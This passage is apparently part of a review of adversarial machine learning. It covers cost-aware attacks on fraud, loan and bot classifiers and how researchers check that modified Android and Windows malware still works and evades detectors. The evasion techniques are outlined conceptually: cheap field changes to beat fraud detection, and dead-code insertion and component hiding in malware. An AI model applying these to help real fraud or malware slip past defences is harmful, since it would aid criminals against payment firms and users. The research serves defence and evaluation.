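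A study could show loan officers a mix of genuine and altered loan applications, without the originals of the altered ones, and ask which they would investigate. If a proposed distance measures plausibility, the officers should flag rows with higher scores more often, even among rows with the same L2 distance. Recording which fields the officers open would also replace the assumed list of ten features with an observed one.

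## Can the attacker's cost and gain take the place of distance?

Even a perfect measure of plausibility would matter only for attackers who need to look inconspicuous. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that attackers on tabular systems care more about the cost of a change and the gain from success than about whether the change is noticeable. They conclude that imperceptibility is badly defined for changes such as raising a payment from $200 to $201 or switching from an Android phone to an iPhone. It may also be irrelevant, since a fraudster who gets $2,000 past a detector does more harm than one who gets $200 past it, however visible the change.

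Kireev and colleagues point out that research from 2005 and 2006 already looked for the lowest-cost way to evade a classifier. Researchers largely switched to distances after the discovery of adversarial images.

### Two limits in dollars

The first threat model gives the attacker a cost budget. If $c(x, x')$ is the price of turning row $x$ into row $x'$, the attacker succeeds with any feasible row for which

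$$f(x') \ne y \quad \text{and} \quad c(x, x') \le \epsilon,$$

where ε is now a sum of money. The second threat model sets a required profit, $\tau$. If a successful attack earns $g(x')$, the attacker goes ahead only when

$$g(x') - c(x, x') \ge \tau.$$

If the changes don't affect the gain, this gives each row its own budget, $g(x) - \tau$.

The cost of changing a feature doesn't have to be proportional to the distance it moves. Kireev and colleagues give the example of "piggybacking", in which a loan applicant pays someone with an excellent credit history to share an account. They assume that each deal costs $10,000 and halves the gap between the applicant's credit score and the maximum of 1. Raising the score from 0.5 to 0.75 then costs the same as raising it from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first change is five times as large.

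For card payments, Kireev and colleagues put the price of disguising the device at $0.10, a new email address at $0.20 and a different type of card at $20. In a presentation of the work, they show a fraudulent $267 payment that gets past the detector once the email domain changes. The table compares that payment with a $15 one, assuming that each change would fool the detector and that the features are one-hot encoded.

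| Change | L2 distance | Cost | Profit on $15 | Profit on $267 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email domain | 1.41 | $0.20 | $14.80 | $266.80 |
| Card type | 1.41 | $20.00 | –$5.00 | $247.00 |
| Device and email domain | 2.00 | $0.30 | $14.70 | $266.70 |

An L2 budget of 1.5 would allow changing the card, which loses money on the small payment, and rule out changing the device and email, which earns $14.70. An attacker who wants at least $10 profit can spend up to $5 on the small payment and $257 on the large one, so no single budget fits both payments.

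### Buying the most progress per dollar

The attack that Kireev and colleagues propose, Universal Greedy, needs the classifier's score but no gradient. It works as follows.

1. List every affordable row that differs from the current one in a single feature.
2. For each, divide the progress towards the wrong answer by the price of the change.
3. Move to the row with the best ratio.
4. Repeat until the classifier gives the wrong answer or no affordable change remains.

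Suppose a new email address costs 20 cents and raises the score for "legitimate" by 0.1, while a new card costs $20 and raises it by 0.4. The email address gives 0.5 per dollar and the card only 0.02, so the attack changes the email first. If the card alone would have been enough, the 20 cents was wasted. In practice, the median attack cost no more than the cheapest possible one, though the average was 1.8 times as high and a few cost over 100 times the minimum.

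Kireev and colleagues tested the attack on logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet, using three datasets. They also measured how accurate the classifiers would be if they ignored every feature an attacker could change, which would make this kind of attack impossible.

| Dataset | Rows | Attacker can change | Gain | Accuracy | Accuracy without those features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 3,400 accounts | Features such as likes and retweets | Number of followers | 77.5% | 77.3% |
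| Card payments | 600,000 | Device, email domain, card type | Amount paid | 75.5% | 68.5% |
| Home loans | 300,000 applications | 28 of 33 features | Amount lent | 68.0% | 55.6% |

Universal Greedy succeeded more often against TabNet on card payments than a version of PGD adapted to the same prices, and it cost less. Successful attacks on payments earned about $10 to $125 on average, depending on the classifier.

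For home loans, the average gain was $400,000 to $600,000, but this counts the whole loan as profit. That assumption fits a fraudster who never intends to repay, but an applicant who exaggerates their income to get a mortgage gains far less. The attack could also change income type, occupation and type of employer separately, at $100 each, so some altered applications may combine details that don't fit together. Domain constraints are still needed to rule out such combinations, even when every change has a price.

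The two threat models gave very different results for the Twitter bots. The attack succeeded 80.2% of the time with a budget of $1,000 per account, but only 21.6% of the time when it had to at least break even, because many accounts weren't worth the expense. The 21.6% figure depends on valuing each follower at a dollar, which is a guess.

A larger dollar budget doesn't always allow more changes either. Kireev and colleagues used budgets of $1, $3, $10 and $30 for card payments. Changing the device and email costs $0.30 in total and changing the card costs $20, so the first three budgets allow the same real changes and the last allows all of them. The listed prices can't explain why the reported success rate rises from 56.6% at $30 to 68.2% with no limit. Wider versions of the same search reached only about 56% with no limit, so the 68.2% may be a mistake.

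### Hardening with prices

Universal Greedy is too slow to generate thousands of training examples, so Kireev and colleagues harden their classifiers with PGD. They replace the epsilon ball with a limit on the total price of the changes and let PGD make part of a categorical change for part of its price. With a budget of $10, PGD can produce an impossible row that is half one card type and half another, but the set it searches also includes every real change the attacker could afford. To harden against an attacker who wants a profit, they give each row its own budget, $g(x) - \tau$, or zero if that is negative.

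Cost-based hardening worked when the attacker spent no more than the defender had assumed. An attacker who spent $1,000 still made large profits against a classifier trained for a budget of $10. On home loans, cost-based hardening did little against profit-seeking attackers, and at some settings it raised their earnings. Profit-based hardening made the classifiers more robust to both profit-seeking attackers and attackers with a fixed budget, but neither method was clearly better against a fixed budget.

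The loan results depend more on the value of each application than on the price of each change. With a required profit of $500,000, the defence ignores loans up to that amount and protects a $900,000 loan against an attacker who spends up to $400,000. Most of the listed changes cost $1,000 or less, so $400,000 buys almost any combination of them. The required profit therefore works mainly as a cut-off for loan size. That sensibly directs protection to the largest losses, but it's a weak test of whether the prices are right.

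### Different prices for raising and lowering a feature

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, label the cost of raising each feature, and separately of lowering it, as negligible, low, medium or high instead of estimating it in dollars. For Twitter spam, lowering the number of tweets costs a spammer almost nothing. They give raising it a medium cost because it makes the account look suspicious, so the cost of a change can include the risk of detection.

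Each label sets how far a feature may move during training. In one setting, the number of tweets can fall by 0.12 of its range but rise by only 0.03. If a decision tree might split at a threshold of 0.50, any training point between 0.47 and 0.62 could cross it. The algorithm puts each of these points on whichever side makes the split worse, and picks the threshold that does best under these conditions.

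Chen and colleagues trained boosted trees on 295,870 examples with 25 features, then used an exact solver to find the lowest-cost change that would evade each classifier under four lists of cost weights. The lists assign different weights to the same labels. List 1, for instance, assigns weights of 1, 2 and 4 per unit to changes labeled negligible, low and medium cost, and excludes high-cost changes. The last four columns give the average cost of evasion in arbitrary units.

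| Training | Accuracy | False positives | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 | List 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Equal limits of 0.03 | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 | 0.070 | 0.062 | 0.054 |
| Equal limits of 0.1 | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 | 0.133 | 0.111 | 0.099 |
| Limits based on list 1 | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 | 0.078 | 0.064 | 0.062 |
| Limits based on list 2 | 97.82% | 2.65% | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.068 |
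| Limits based on list 3 | 94.54% | 5.91% | 0.109 | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.074 |
| Limits based on list 4 | 96.48% | 4.75% | 0.054 | 0.041 | 0.051 | 0.051 |

The cost-aware rows show the best of several settings for each list. In the main result, evasion became 10.6 times as expensive under list 1. Equal limits of 0.1 made it 15.6 times as expensive, but the classifier then flagged 12% of harmless links.

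The classifier based on list 2 is the best case for cost-aware training. It was more accurate than the one with equal limits of 0.03, gave fewer false alarms and raised the attacker's cost of evasion by 13% to 30%. Its limits were 0.09, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03, never smaller than the equal ones. This rules out Chen and colleagues' explanation for such gains here, which is that equal limits let the attacker change every feature by the same large amount.

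The training algorithm may be a better explanation. The classifiers with equal limits were trained with an older algorithm. On four other datasets, evading the new algorithm's boosted trees took changes about 25% larger on average than evading the older algorithm's, even when both used equal limits. Running the new algorithm with equal limits on the spam data would show how much the prices add to robustness.

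### When the prices are wrong

Kireev and colleagues took some prices from darknet markets but chose others for illustration, such as $1,000 for a forged diploma. They say their main limitation is that the defender has to estimate the attacker's aim, prices, budget and gains. A wrong price can mislead the defender just as a badly chosen epsilon can. If the defender thinks a new card costs $20 and the real price is $5, payments between $5 and $20 look safe when they aren't.

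Prices also differ between attackers. A fraudster who already holds a hundred stolen cards pays almost nothing to switch card types, and one purchase of software that disguises a device may cover thousands of payments. Adding up a fixed price per feature can't represent either case, and it leaves out the cost of querying the detector while searching for an attack.

Defences can also change the attacker's costs. In *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026) study people who alter their data, at some cost, to get a better decision from an algorithm. They argue that most such work wrongly treats this cost as fixed, because current decisions influence later costs. Their method plans over two stages and guards against a range of possible costs that depends on the earlier decision.

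One reply to these objections is that the defender needs only a lower bound on each price. If no estimate is above the true price, every change the attacker can afford is also affordable in the defender's model, provided the defender does not underestimate the attacker's budget or gain. But very low estimates are useless. If the model treats every change as free, the defender might as well ignore all the features an attacker can change. Ignoring them barely reduces accuracy on the Twitter bots, but lowers it by seven percentage points on card payments.

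Some conclusions hold even if the prices are badly wrong. On card payments, Universal Greedy succeeded 45.3% of the time with a budget of $10, averaged over the three classifiers. At that budget it could change only the device and the email domain, for at most $0.30. Even if both changes cost 30 times as much, they would still fit within the $10 budget.

The four price lists in the spam experiment also test how much the exact weights matter. They seem to have mattered little, since the classifier trained with list 3 was at least as expensive to evade under every list as the classifiers trained for that list. But each feature has the same label in all four lists, so the test doesn't show what happens when a defender mistakes a cheap change for an expensive one.

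Kireev and colleagues also let the attacker change the payment amount, at a cost of $1 for each extra dollar. Attacks on the unhardened classifiers succeeded about as often and earned about as much as before. Earnings stayed stable partly because each extra dollar costs exactly what it earns. Under this rule, raising a payment from $200 to $2,000 brings no extra profit, although that was their own example of a change worth worrying about. Profit-based hardening still helped, but stronger settings no longer reliably gave better protection.

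*Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang, 2024) represents possible changes as a network of arrows between rows. It assumes that the defender knows only a collection of candidate networks, one of which may be correct, and proves limits on how much worse the defender's decisions can be over time than those of the best fixed rule. This approach allows for uncertainty about which changes are possible, but someone still has to supply the candidate networks.

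### Attacker costs in recent fraud research

Recent work on financial fraud still relies mostly on distances or on fixed lists of what an attacker can change. *Foe for Fraud* (2025), a study of attacks on credit-card fraud detectors, describes its changes as imperceptible. Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, allows each standardised feature to move by 0.05 and estimates that the attacks raise a lender's expected losses by about 5%. The estimate does not cover what the attacker would have to spend.

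Zeng and colleagues hold credit-bureau records fixed in their most restricted attack, while Kireev and colleagues let an applicant improve an outside credit score for $10,000 each time. Treating such features as unchangeable is reasonable for a thief with a stolen card, but less so for someone planning to default on a $500,000 loan. Ben-Tov and colleagues call CaFA cost-aware, but its costs measure the size and number of changes, not money.

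A payment company could use its own records to estimate what it costs fraudsters to change some payment details. After declining a fraudulent payment, it could record which details the same fraudster changes before trying again. Details that fraudsters change often are probably cheap to change, and if they suddenly start changing one more often, it may have become cheaper. The estimates would miss fraudsters who change so much that the company can't link their attempts.

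## How is the realism of modified malware checked?

Scoring an attack by the resources each change requires assumes that the result still works for the attacker. For malware, researchers have to check this on the altered program itself. Some only confirm that the altered file has the right structure, while others run it and compare its behaviour with the original's. These checks can give very different results for the same attack.

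### Four requirements for a real attack

Pierazzi and colleagues define the problem space and list the conditions an attack in it must satisfy. The attacker starts with a program $z$ and applies a series of edits $T$ to get $T(z)$.

- **Available transformations:** the attacker must know how to make each edit.
- **Preserved semantics:** $z$ and $T(z)$ must give the same results in a chosen set of behaviour tests.
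- **Plausibility:** $T(z)$ must resemble a genuine object of its kind.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** $T(z)$ must survive any cleaning that a defender might apply without machine learning, such as deleting code that can never run.

Pierazzi and colleagues note that image attacks use a single norm limit to test both preserved meaning and plausibility. Programs need separate tests, and the attacks they reviewed vary widely in how they handle plausibility. One attack on software that identifies a programmer from source code included a survey of developers. For a PDF attack, the only requirement was that the file still open in a reader, and an attack that adds bytes to Windows programs was designed without considering plausibility.

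Their formal condition for preprocessing, $A(T(z)) = T(z)$, seems too strict because it requires the cleaning step $A$ to leave the altered program unchanged. A step that only reset a date stored in the file would violate the condition, even though the program might evade the classifier just as well afterwards. Testing whether the cleaned program still evades the classifier would be more useful.

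### Side-effect features

An attacker who wants the features $x + \delta$ has to edit the program itself, because φ usually can't be run backwards. An edit meant to change one feature often changes others. A new call to a system function may need valid inputs and supporting code, for example, and the classifier may count those as features too. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features, written $\eta$:

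$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta.$$

Side effects can push the classifier's score either way. Suppose hiding one suspicious feature lowers the maliciousness score by 1 but unavoidably adds another feature that raises it by 1. In feature space, hiding the feature looks twice as good as a different edit that lowers the score by 0.5 without side effects, but on the real program only the second edit lowers the score.

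In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of an Android attack that Pierazzi and colleagues developed. They tested it against Drebin, a linear classifier whose features record whether an app contains certain components, and Sec-SVM, a version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Against Drebin, the attack was meant to change an average of 5.0 features but changed 20.7. Against Sec-SVM, it was meant to change 13.3 but changed 26.6.

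The features are binary, so the L2 distance is the square root of the number of features changed. For an app with the average figures for Drebin, the distance is about 2.2 for the planned changes and 4.5 for the finished app. With a limit of ε = 3, a researcher would accept the planned changes but reject the finished app.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the constraints that real objects impose on features. The reverse holds if the attacker also knows how to edit the object to produce every allowed change of features, as with pixels, but it does not hold in general. Feature-space tests therefore have a legitimate use. If a defender could prove that no feature vector satisfying those constraints evades the classifier, no real program could evade it either. But a failed run of PGD does not prove this, and the constraints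 must allow for the side effects of edits. A proof that covered only the ball of radius 3 would not cover the app in the example.

### A perfect success rate and a stricter test

To test whether real attacks work at scale, Pierazzi and colleagues collected 152,632 harmless and 17,625 malicious Android apps from 2017 and 2018. Their attack inserts code from harmless apps into malware, where it never runs. For each classifier, they attacked only the malware it already recognised, which was 5,330 apps for Drebin and 4,108 for Sec-SVM.

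Every altered app that was successfully built evaded the classifier it targeted, and building one took less than two minutes. Sec-SVM forced the attack to add more features but didn't stop it. The altered apps' size and similar statistics stayed within the range of ordinary apps.

The 100% success rate excludes apps on which the editing software crashed. Pierazzi and colleagues considered those crashes faults in a research prototype. Excluding them is fair when testing whether the classifier has a weakness, but less so when estimating how often an attacker would succeed. To preserve the apps' behaviour, they relied mainly on adding code that never runs, which shouldn't affect the rest of the app. They also installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, but called this a smoke test, a quick check for basic damage.

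Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]* that attackers could realistically produce thousands of adversarial malware samples automatically. They also examine adversarial training in several scenarios. Evidence from other work on adversarial training is mixed. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024) reports that training on realisable examples improves the robustness of Android classifiers only under certain conditions.

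Scano and colleagues then tested this attack and three others more strictly. They ran original and altered apps on a real phone, four minutes for each pair, and recorded calls to security-relevant system functions. An altered app passed if it didn't crash, never ran the inserted code and called every monitored function that the original had called.

| Attack | Installs | Runs without crashing | Also makes the original's monitored calls |
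|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Same attack, one fault repaired | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Same attack, two faults repaired | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The original code produced only 4 apps from 100 attempts against Drebin, and these installed but didn't run. It produced none against Sec-SVM. With one fault repaired, all 100 apps installed, but none of the 50 that the researchers tried to run worked, so a successful installation doesn't show that an app works.

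After Scano and colleagues repaired both faults, every app they tried ran, so the attack's design seems sounder than its implementation. But only 32 of the 50 apps made all the expected calls (the study's text gives 38). They think the conditions added to keep the new code from running sometimes affected the rest of the app. If so, the claim that the attack preserves behaviour "by construction" still needs to be tested.

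The comparison has some weaknesses. Scano and colleagues designed both the test and DroidBreaker, the attack that did best on it. They couldn't get ADE to produce any apps from their own data, so they tested examples its developers had released, which were made from different malware. The samples are also small. If the 50 apps are a random sample, 28 passes are compatible with a true pass rate from about 41% to 70%.

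All four of DroidBreaker's failures seem to come from the test rather than the attack. Two of the apps also broke when the researchers took them apart and rebuilt them unchanged, and the software that records calls didn't work on the other two. The other attacks probably have a few such false failures too, but not enough to explain 22 failures out of 50.

Failures like these lower the real success rate. AdvDroidZero evaded Drebin 84% of the time on one of the datasets. Scano and colleagues multiply this by the share of apps that still worked and get 48%. Multiplying assumes that evasion and preserved behaviour are independent. If 84 of 100 apps evade and 56 work, the number that do both could be anything from 40 to 56. Testing whether each evasive app still works would give the actual number.

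### What a behaviour test can miss

Some realism checks are done without running the program. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) describes attacks on Windows malware as preserving function because the altered files passed four format checks, at rates of 94.2%, 91.8%, 96.1% and 87.3%. A well-formed file can still crash or do nothing, so these rates are at best an upper limit on the share of programs that still worked.

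The combined figures also look wrong. The combined pass rate of 92.4% is the average of the four checks' pass rates. If a file has to pass every check, the combined rate can't exceed the lowest of the four, 87.3%, and could be as low as 69.4%. The study then multiplies the 29.3% evasion rate by 92.4% twice to get an "overall success" of 24.9%, which double-counts the same failures.

Studies that ran the altered malware report that it usually still worked, but they chose their samples differently. Rosenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack Against State of the Art API Call Based Malware Classifiers*, monitored programs in a sandbox before and after modification and judged all 18,000 altered ones functional. *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors* (2020) compared behaviour reports for 6,037 altered programs and also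 found that every one worked. But this study had first excluded non-functional samples, which made up more than 90% of its original collection. Its result applies to malware that runs readily in an analysis system, which may be easier to modify without breaking it than other malware.

*Tarallo* (2025) reports a lower rate: across five runs each of the original and altered malware, the function was the same in 89% of cases. Repeated runs matter because malware may choose files at random or contact a server that answers only sometimes, and such variation can look like damage in a single comparison. Comparing the original with itself across several runs would show how often the test raises a false alarm.

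A test can also pass a program that no longer works. Some malware hides its malicious behaviour when it detects a sandbox, so the original and the altered version can behave identically there even if the edits destroyed the malicious part. Scano and colleagues used a physical phone partly for this reason. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) instead tests each kind of edit on harmless programs, which have no malicious behaviour to hide. This gives clearer evidence about the edits, but it doesn't test the finished malware, where edits that are safe separately might conflict.

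Even comparing recorded calls can miss a change in what malware does. Scano and colleagues check whether the same functions appear, so spyware that still calls the function for sending data would pass even if it now sent an empty message. They also record for only four minutes. Rosenberg and colleagues came closer to testing the attacker's purpose when they modified WannaCry, which encrypts a victim's files and demands a ransom, and confirmed that it still encrypted files. But they did this by hand, for one program.

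Detailed tests take time, which explains many of the small samples. *Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection* (2023) compares 50 pairs of apps and reports no differences in how they ran or looked. Even with no failures in 50 pairs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) calls it unrealistic to run every altered program in a sandbox. At four minutes per pair, 18,000 pairs would take 50 days on one phone. But many machines can share the work, and a random sample of a few hundred pairs would be enough to estimate the failure rate fairly precisely.

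Attackers and researchers can avoid much of this testing by making only safer edits. *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020) describes a trade-off: invasive edits require running each modified file, while edits to parts of a Windows file that don't affect how it works are faster to make but often weaker. A success rate for the safer edits may understate what a more patient attacker could do.

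### Edits, bytes and queries

Researchers often report how much an attack changed the malware, either to suggest that the result is inconspicuous or to show that the attack was efficient. Scano and colleagues report several such measures for DroidBreaker and for the repaired version of Pierazzi and colleagues' attack.

| Average change | Pierazzi and colleagues, repaired | DroidBreaker |
|---|---|---|
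| Features changed, Drebin | 20.7 | 1.0 |
| Features changed, Sec-SVM | 26.6 | 6.2 |
| App components changed | 913.5 | 8.6 |
| Growth in file size | 23.87% (about 1 MB) | 0.17% (about 0.01 MB) |

DroidBreaker makes the smaller change on every measure, but the size of the gap depends on what is counted. Against Sec-SVM it changed about a quarter as many features, while overall it changed about a hundredth as many components. The detectors use only 10,000 selected features, so much of the added material doesn't appear in the feature space. L2 distance therefore doesn't measure that material, although an analyst who opened the app might notice it.

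The number of edits is a poor measure of effort or visibility because one edit can add a single line or an entire module. The count is more useful when all the edits are of one kind. More edits give an attack more chances to break the program, and DroidBreaker made smaller changes than the attack it was compared with and preserved behaviour more often. But the two attacks also use different kinds of edit, so the comparison doesn't show that the size of the changes caused the difference.

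The amount of added content has the same problem as distance, since people who receive an app normally don't have the original to compare it with. An extra megabyte would stand out among apps that are usually tiny, but not among apps of many megabytes. Pierazzi and colleagues compared altered apps with the ordinary range of app sizes, which is better evidence of plausibility than percentage growth. The comparison still covers only a few statistics, and an app of normal size can contain very odd code.

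A related approach compares whole files. An exact fingerprint, or hash, changes completely after any edit, so it only shows whether two files are identical. Similarity scores estimate how much content the files share, which can help an analyst link a new sample to a known family. But they don't measure whether the modified program still works as it did before, since one wrong byte can break a program with a high score, and a program with a low score may behave the same as the original.

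The number of queries measures how often the attacker had to consult the detector, not how realistic the resulting app is. On the older of two datasets, DroidBreaker evaded four detectors 94% to 100% of the time within 10 queries. AdvDroidZero did so 45% to 88% of the time within 10 queries and 70% to 93% within 40. This difference matters to a defender who limits or monitors queries. The count leaves out work the attacker does without consulting the detector, such as testing whether edits break the app.

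The detector in these experiments returned a score, which shows whether an edit helped even when the app is still labelled malicious. A product that returns only the label reveals much less, so an attack that needs 10 queries in the experiment could need many more against the product.

### Fooling the classifier but not the whole system

A working program that fools a classifier may still be easy to catch by other means. The attack by Rosenberg and colleagues passed their sandbox test all 18,000 times, but Pierazzi and colleagues point out that it leaves traces that a defender can easily find without machine learning. It also relies on calls that do nothing, which a defender could filter out after watching the program run. Judged by the four requirements, the attack does well on preserved semantics but badly on robustness to preprocessing.

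How useful a preprocessing test is depends on which defences the researcher thinks of. An attack can survive the removal of unused code but be caught by a simple search for a pattern that its editing software leaves in every file. This pattern may not appear until many people use the same software, so it is hard to test for in advance.

Scano and colleagues tested DroidBreaker against VirusTotal, a service that submits a file to about 70 commercial scanners. With at most 10 queries per app, the average share of scanners that flagged the malware fell from 27% to 13%, or from about 19 scanners to 9. In a control group, they changed only the digital signature, and the share fell to 22%. So about 5 points of the 14-point drop may be unrelated to the changes to the app's contents.

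Nine scanners are still enough to identify an app as suspicious. In one of the two datasets that Scano and colleagues used, an app counts as malware if more than four scanners flag it, so the average altered app would keep its label. But a phone usually has one scanner at most, so whether the attack succeeds depends on whether the victim has one of the nine scanners that flag the app.

### Distances defined on the file

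All of these checks assess a finished example, whereas a distance defined on the file itself could replace L2 as the limit on what an attack may change. Demetrio and colleagues note that bytes are categories with no natural distance between them, so L2 is as unsuitable for raw bytes as for protocol names coded as integers.

Edit distance avoids this by counting the fewest bytes that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one file into another. Take these two short sequences:

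- Original: 10, 20, 30, 40, 50
- Altered: 99, 10, 20, 35, 40, 50

The edit distance is 2, one for inserting 99 at the start and one for replacing 30 with 35. All of the first five bytes differ when compared position by position, because the insertion shifted the original bytes by one position. The L2 distance over those five bytes is about 90.8. If the inserted byte were 11 instead of 99, the L2 distance would fall to about 18.1, while the edit distance would remain 2.

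A computer can find the edit distance by working through the files from the start. If $D(i,j)$ is the distance between the first $i$ bytes of one file and the first $j$ of the other, then

$$D(i,j) = \min\begin{cases} D(i-1,j) + 1 & \text{(delete)} \\ D(i,j-1) + 1 & \text{(insert)} \\ D(i-1,j-1) + c & \text{(keep or replace)} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is 0 if the two latest bytes match and 1 if they don't.

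Edit distance handles shifted content well, but it doesn't measure whether a program works. Changing one byte of the two-byte signature at the start of a Windows program is an edit distance of 1, but it stops the system from running the file. The harmless padding of 100,000 zeros in the earlier example is an edit distance of 100,000, so a threshold of 1,000 would accept the broken program and reject the working one.

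The threshold has a clearer purpose in a robustness certificate, a proof that no change within a given distance can alter the classifier's answer. RS-Del certifies sequence classifiers for edit distance by deleting bytes at random. The principle is easiest to see for insertions. Suppose a detector makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte of each copy with 99.5% probability, and calls the file malicious if more than half of the copies look malicious. Suppose also that, for one piece of malware, 99% of the copies look malicious.

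Now an attacker inserts $n$ bytes. The chance that random deletion removes all of them from a copy is $0.995^n$, and in that case the copy is no different from one made from the original. The share of copies that look malicious is therefore at least

$$0.99 \times 0.995^n.$$

This stays above one half up to $n = 136$. No insertion of 136 bytes or fewer can evade the detector, wherever the attacker puts them and whatever they are. (In practice the defender has to estimate the 99% from a sample of copies, so the safe number is a little lower.)

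The files within this distance include many broken programs. They make the guarantee harder to achieve but don't make it false, because a detector that resists every file within the distance also resists the working ones. Robust accuracy under PGD is different, because impossible examples can make a detector look weaker than it is.

A certificate can't establish that attackers will stay inside the ball. Demetrio and colleagues evaded most of their detectors by changing roughly 2% of the bytes, which is about 10,000 bytes in a 500,000-byte program. A certificate for 136 bytes would not cover such an attack. The 136 figure depends on the deletion rate and the detector's confidence, not on what an attacker would find difficult.

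For PDFs, the distance can instead be based on the document's structure. A PDF is a tree of objects, and the subtree distance between two files is the number of branches directly below the root that differ. Inserting one branch that contains 500 pages gives a distance of 1, even if it adds a million bytes. A guarantee at distance 1 therefore covers a large, easy edit that a small byte limit would exclude.

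Subtree distance still needs a threshold, and the distance depends on how the attacker arranges the content. Spreading the same 500 pages over 20 new branches raises it to 20. Removing the branch that holds the malicious script is a distance of only 1 but makes the document harmless. Subtree distance reflects the operations an attacker performs more closely than L2 does, but neither measure distinguishes edits that keep the malware working from edits that break it.

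A defender can sometimes avoid the threshold by guaranteeing resistance to any amount of one kind of edit. For example, a linear classifier might record which components an app contains and have no negative weights. Adding components can then never lower the app's malware score, so an attack that only adds them will fail. However, such a classifier can't treat any component as a sign that an app is harmless, which may cause more false alarms. The guarantee also doesn't cover attacks like DroidBreaker, which hides existing components as well as adding new ones.
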